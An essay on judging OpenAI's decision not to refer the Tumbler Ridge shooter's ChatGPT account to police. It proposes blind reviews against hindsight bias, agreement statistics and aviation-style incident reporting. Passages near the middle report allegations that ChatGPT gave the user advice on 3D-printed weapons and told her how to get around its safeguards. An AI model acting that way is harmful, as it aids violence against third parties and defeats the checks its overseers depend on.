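Trying to list ten ways roughly doubled the bias, from about 10 points to about 20. The students found the task hard and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the other side never had much chance. The benefit of listing two is much less certain, because with about 20 students in each group, the 54.3 per cent was not reliably different from either of the two figures above it. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a later study of a football game and the 2000 American presidential election, found that trying to list twelve alternatives also increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own ignorance.

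Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three alternatives at most. Someone judging OpenAI's decision could briefly explain how Van Rootselaar's messages might not have led to violence, for example because she was only fantasising or because a relative stepped in. This precaution would take little effort, but nobody should expect it to cancel the effect of eight deaths on the reviewer's judgment.

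Hiding the outcome from reviewers works better, because then they don't have to try to ignore it. The radiologists who re-read old mammograms, for example, did not know which patients had cancer.

### A review in six steps

A review of a missed referral could use the same method:

1. **Freeze the record.** As soon as the company learns of the attack, someone from outside the team that made the decision copies the file as it stood on the day. The copy includes the messages the reviewers opened, the software's score, the rule in force and any notes. Anything written later stays out.
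2. **Add comparison files.** Investigators mix the case with others from the same period that had similar scores and, as far as anyone knows, came to nothing. They remove names and places.
3. **Use reviewers who don't know the outcomes.** People with the same training as the original staff read every file separately, decide whether to refer the user, and write down how likely they think violence is. Whoever hands out the files shouldn't know the outcomes either.
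4. **Measure how often the reviewers agree.**
5. **Test other thresholds on the whole set,** counting the false alarms as well as the catches.
6. **Reveal the outcome.** Investigators then go back over the case and look for faults in detection, escalation and follow-up.

The frozen record should contain what the decider knew, which Baron and Hershey distinguish from what the judge knows. It should also have exact times, because people misremember when they became worried. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched an event unfold and kept estimating how it would end. Afterwards, the participants remembered quite well how their confidence had grown, but they thought it had grown earlier than it had. An OpenAI employee who became alarmed on the third day of messages may sincerely remember being alarmed on the first.

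Hindsight bias grows with time, so the company should take written statements from its staff within days. Investigators should also be wary of vivid reconstructions. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs review, a computer animation of a road accident produced more than twice as much bias as text and a diagram did.

The reviewers will probably guess why they are there. If they suspect that one of the files belongs to a killer, they may refer more users than they normally would. Their overall referral rate would then be too high, but the comparison between files would still be useful, since they would be suspicious of every file. Investigators could measure the effect by giving some reviewers a set that doesn't include the killer's file.

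Agreement needs careful measurement because reviewers who refer very few users will agree most of the time by luck. Suppose that two reviewers each refer 10 of 100 files and have only five of those in common. They agree on 90 files, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked 10 files at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

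Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa means that what happens to a user depends heavily on who opens the file.

To test other thresholds, investigators need two samples. Suppose a company banned 5,000 accounts for violent content in a year, and six of the owners later attacked someone. A random sample of 500 accounts is good for estimating false alarms. If reviewers refer 10 of the 500 under the old rule and 60 under a new one, the new rule would have produced about 600 referrals that year instead of about 100. But the sample will more likely than not include none of the six attackers, so it can't show how many of them the new rule would catch.

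The company can look for the attackers separately by checking its own records for people whom prosecutors have charged with violent attacks. This would miss anyone who used a false name, but it wouldn't send any harmless user's name to the police. Reviewers then read those six files blind, mixed in with the rest. Suppose they refer two of the six under the old rule and five under the new one. They would then catch three more attackers for about 500 more referrals. That means about 0.6 per cent of the extra referrals are attackers, just above the break-even probability of 0.5 per cent from the earlier example.

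But if one of those three is the killer whose case prompted the review, the company may have written the new rule with her in mind, and including her in the test overstates how well the rule works. Without her, the yield is 0.4 per cent, and the new rule no longer looks worthwhile. With numbers this small, the true yield could easily be above or below the level that would justify the rule. Honest reviewers would say so in their report, and several companies could get a firmer answer by pooling their cases.

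### What the review would need in the Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company identified Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities". The natural comparison would be with other accounts it identified under the same heading in the first half of 2025. OpenAI also has the reviewers' notes and the staff messages, which the families' lawyers can seek through the courts.

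The RCMP has records of its visits to the home. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the RCMP was also examining electronic devices and online activity after the attack. Hospitals hold the shooter's medical records. Roblox banned an account associated with her, according to RED FM's *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect’s account prior to attack* (2026). None of these records belong in the blind reading, because OpenAI's reviewers didn't have them, but investigators will want them later.

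The reviewers would start with the test that OpenAI applied in June 2025, a "credible and imminent" risk. What they decided about Van Rootselaar's file would mean little without their decisions about the others:

| Reviewers who refer her file | How often they refer similar files | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Rarely | Her file stood out, and OpenAI applied its own test badly |
| Most | Often | The reviewers read the test more loosely than OpenAI did, for everyone |
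| About half | About half the time | The test is too vague to give consistent results |
| Few | Rarely | The decision was a normal one under that test, and any fault lies in the test or elsewhere |

A small panel would provide too little data to distinguish these results. If 9 of 12 reviewers referred her file, the share of all such reviewers who would refer it could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent. If 30 of 40 did, the range would narrow to between 59 and 87 per cent.

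The public evidence leaves open how much the account's earlier messages mattered. To find out, investigators could give half the reviewers only the June messages and the other half the whole history, including the spring message about a "mass casualty attack". If few people in the first group referred her and most in the second did, the spring messages were decisive, and it would matter a great deal whether OpenAI's staff ever saw them.

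Investigators could also ask a new group of people, who don't know what the account's owner did, to apply the looser criteria. This would test O'Leary's claim that OpenAI would now refer the account. If the group also wanted to refer a third of the comparison files, Canadians would learn that the new protocol would lead to many other referrals too.

Knowing the outcome helps investigators decide where to look. They can ask why the software flagged the account in June and apparently not in the spring, who overruled the employees who wanted to call the police and on what grounds, and why OpenAI missed the second account for so long. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that Van Rootselaar carried on graphic violent fantasies with ChatGPT in the months before the attack. If that is right, the company had more chances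 to catch her, and it needs to explain each one.

Investigators should be equally careful about how they establish these facts. The magazine Mother Jones first reported in September that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press noted that the article did not describe its sources, but British Columbia's attorney general said it had shocked her. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, the reporter was still trying to get answers from OpenAI afterwards. An investigator with access to the complete logs could check the allegation in an afternoon.

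A fair review would take the same care with OpenAI's conduct just after the attack. The Canadian site Seek Your Sounds reports that the company met provincial officials the next day, in a meeting arranged before the shooting, and did not mention the account. The omission looks terrible in hindsight, but whether it was a fault depends on whether anyone at OpenAI had already connected the account with the shooter and told the company's representatives at the meeting.

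### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

This question is separate from whether OpenAI should have made a referral. In June 2025 its staff didn't know that the police had been to the house, so they could only go by what police usually do with such a warning. Evidence about whether this particular police force would have acted wouldn't make OpenAI's decision right or wrong. The families still want an answer, and their lawsuits may depend on it.

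The police had already dealt with the family several times and had returned the guns they once seized, so they might have filed the chats away with everything else. But the chats might also have given them the information they lacked and led them to look again at the guns.

Investigators could use another blind experiment to estimate how much a referral would have changed what the police did. They would give the police file, as it stood in June 2025, to experienced officers elsewhere who didn't recognise the case, and give half of them the chats as well. Suppose that 10 per cent of the officers without the chats, and 30 per cent of those with them, would try to remove any guns from the home. The chats would then have raised the chance of police trying to remove the guns by 20 percentage points. If trying to do so would have had an even chance of preventing the attack eight months later, a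 referral would have had about a one in ten chance of preventing it.

The figures are invented, and officers may well do more in a paper exercise than on a busy night shift. The RCMP could check the results against its records, which should show what officers did after the referrals OpenAI has made in Canada since the attack. It could also find out whether the guns used in February were in the home the previous summer. If they weren't, removing guns in June would probably have achieved less.

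A referral also has to reach the right officers. Two days after the attack, OpenAI asked the province for contact information for the RCMP, according to Seek Your Sounds. That suggests it had no direct contact with the force, so a warning in June 2025 might have arrived late or gone to the wrong officers. The German broadcaster DW reports that the company has since set up a direct channel with the police. This is an improvement whether or not the threshold was right, because it makes any referral more likely to help.

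### Between a ban and the police

OpenAI says it avoids referring too many users to the police because a police visit can be distressing. It made the same point to the Globe and Mail about young people in particular, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson. This is a reasonable argument against calling the police on weak evidence, but it doesn't apply to responses that don't involve them.

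OpenAI could have shown Van Rootselaar the number of a local crisis service, asked an outside threat assessor for an opinion without giving her name, or set a date to look at the file again. It could also have watched closely for a new account. The company had a system for catching returning users, but the public record doesn't show that reviewers could ask for special attention to a particular person. O'Leary promised in the letter that OpenAI would concentrate on "the highest risk offenders" in future, which suggests that the old system may not have done so.

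A review should establish what choices the staff had. A staff member who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of violence, and who can only close the account or call the police, is likely to close the account. If OpenAI gave its staff no option in between, that was a fault in June 2025, and it would have been one even if Van Rootselaar had never hurt anybody.

After a ban, the company can no longer see what the user writes unless the user comes back, which is a reason to decide about a referral, or at least a later check, before closing the account. Leaving a dangerous person's account open to watch it would be hard to defend, and the plaintiffs already accuse OpenAI of supplying ChatGPT to someone it knew to be violent.

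### Records to keep before anything happens

Much of this review would be guesswork without good records, and a company has to start keeping them long before it needs them.

An AI company should write down its reasons for each threshold, including how likely it thinks police are to help and how many false alarms it will accept for each person it catches. If OpenAI had such a document from early 2025, outsiders could argue about its assumptions instead of guessing at its values. They could also see whether anyone had listed harm to the company's reputation as a reason against a referral.

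AI companies should keep a log of close decisions. Each reviewer would enter a probability before discussing the case, so that later knowledge can't alter it, and a manager who overruled a recommendation would have to give a reason. Over a year, the log would show how often staff urged a referral and how often managers refused. We don't have those figures now, so we can't tell how unusual the dissent over Van Rootselaar was.

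A log can also help reviewers improve. Roese and Vohs conclude that experience protects people from hindsight bias only in fields with clear and frequent feedback, such as weather forecasting. People who refer users to the police get almost no such feedback, because so few of those users attack anyone. With a log, they could at least learn how often they correctly predict more common events, such as whether a banned user will try to return.

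Regular audits would cover the users whom reviewers decided not to refer. Each quarter, a second team could read a sample of these users' files without knowing what the first team had decided. The sample would come from the close calls, because most users are nowhere near the threshold and reading their files would mostly waste the auditors' time. Suppose 10,000 close calls a quarter end without a referral. If the second team reads 300 of those files and would refer six, that suggests the teams would disagree about roughly 200 of the 10,000. The audit would show how consistently the company applies its rule before anyone dies, though not which team is right.

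O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems, which is different from auditing people's decisions. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Would open communication from Open AI have helped prevent this tragedy?* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, acknowledged the company's commitments but said that "we have not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying them out.

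A log showing that a manager overruled a warning would help a plaintiff suing the company, so a cautious company has a reason to write down as little as possible. Aviation has faced the same problem.

### How aviation investigates

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't fine an airline or change a rule. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, think this lack of power is one reason the process works. Companies and outside experts take part in an investigation because they want the information and have less to fear from sharing it. American law also keeps the board's conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, so families have to prove their case with other evidence.

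Events that stop short of a crash go to a different body. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator chose NASA to run it, and NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. Reporters also get some protection from penalties. Wei and Heim call the system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting.

A study of nine dangerous industries found that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because the two need opposite rules. People will describe a mistake frankly if nobody can use the description against them, but a regulator who wants to punish the mistake needs names. The study proposes building several systems, each with one purpose.

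AI has nothing comparable yet. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specifically for general-purpose AI by November 2025, and the EU's were not yet in operation. These rules mostly require companies to report to governments, which suits accountability better than learning. Volunteers run public databases of AI incidents, but companies contribute little to them, and the entries often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat.

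A missed referral is also hard to fit into such schemes. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. OpenAI's decision in June 2025 was a human judgement about a customer that would have looked routine at the time. A reporting scheme meant to improve thresholds would have to cover borderline decisions as well as disasters.

Independent reviewers can still have hindsight bias. A crash investigator with no airline to protect still knows that the plane crashed, and so may think the pilots' mistakes were more obvious than they were at the time. An independent board for AI would remove OpenAI's conflict of interest from the review, but it would also need the blind reading to deal with hindsight.

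Crash investigators also have an easier job in some respects. A flight recorder automatically preserves what happened, and investigators know roughly how many flights landed safely. An AI board would need legal power to make companies preserve their files and hand over the comparison cases, since no company will want to share decisions that may embarrass it.

### Objections

**A famous case is hard to disguise.** Canadians who follow the news would recognise the Tumbler Ridge case even if the names and places were changed, especially now that newspapers have printed the chats. Investigators could recruit reviewers in countries where the story got little coverage, ask them at the end whether they recognised any file, and discard the answers of those who did. They could also use a language model whose training data ends before February 2026, so it can't have learned about the attack. The model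 could read thousands of comparison files in a day, but its verdict would not show what a trained person would have decided.

If all of that fails, the investigators can test the rule on other attackers whose chats never made the news. After any future attack, the company could arrange a blind reading in the first days, before word spreads among its staff.

**Reading the comparison files would intrude on the privacy of harmless people.** A review of 500 accounts would expose the violent fantasies of nearly 500 such people to strangers without their consent. Outside reviewers could limit the intrusion by reading the files on the company's premises, with names removed, and publishing only totals. The intrusion that remains has to be weighed against the much larger one that follows if a company lowers its threshold without such a review and reports hundreds of these people to the police.

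Publishing too much could also help attackers. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about misuse carries risks, and a user who knows which phrases lead to a referral can avoid them. The public needs to know how many people a rule flags and how many of them are harmless, but not which phrases it looks for.

**Victims are owed an explanation as well as statistics.** Edelson called on OpenAI to "come clean about what it knew in June". The families are entitled to that, and to hear who made the decision and why. A blind review serves a different purpose and shouldn't delay that explanation. Courts can decide who is responsible while a separate body works on prevention, much as in aviation.

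Judge Corley's order made the chats public, which made a blind review harder. But a blind review could also greatly strengthen the plaintiffs' case. If 35 out of 40 reviewers who had never heard of Tumbler Ridge wanted to refer this user, and hardly any of the other users, OpenAI could no longer blame the criticism on hindsight.

Some companies will certainly use hindsight bias as an excuse, because it is convenient and psychologists recognize the term. But "nobody could have known" is a factual claim, and the company that makes it usually holds the evidence. It can give the frozen record and the comparison files to independent reviewers to find out whether people without hindsight would have acted differently. If it refuses, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the file was as bad as the outcome suggests.
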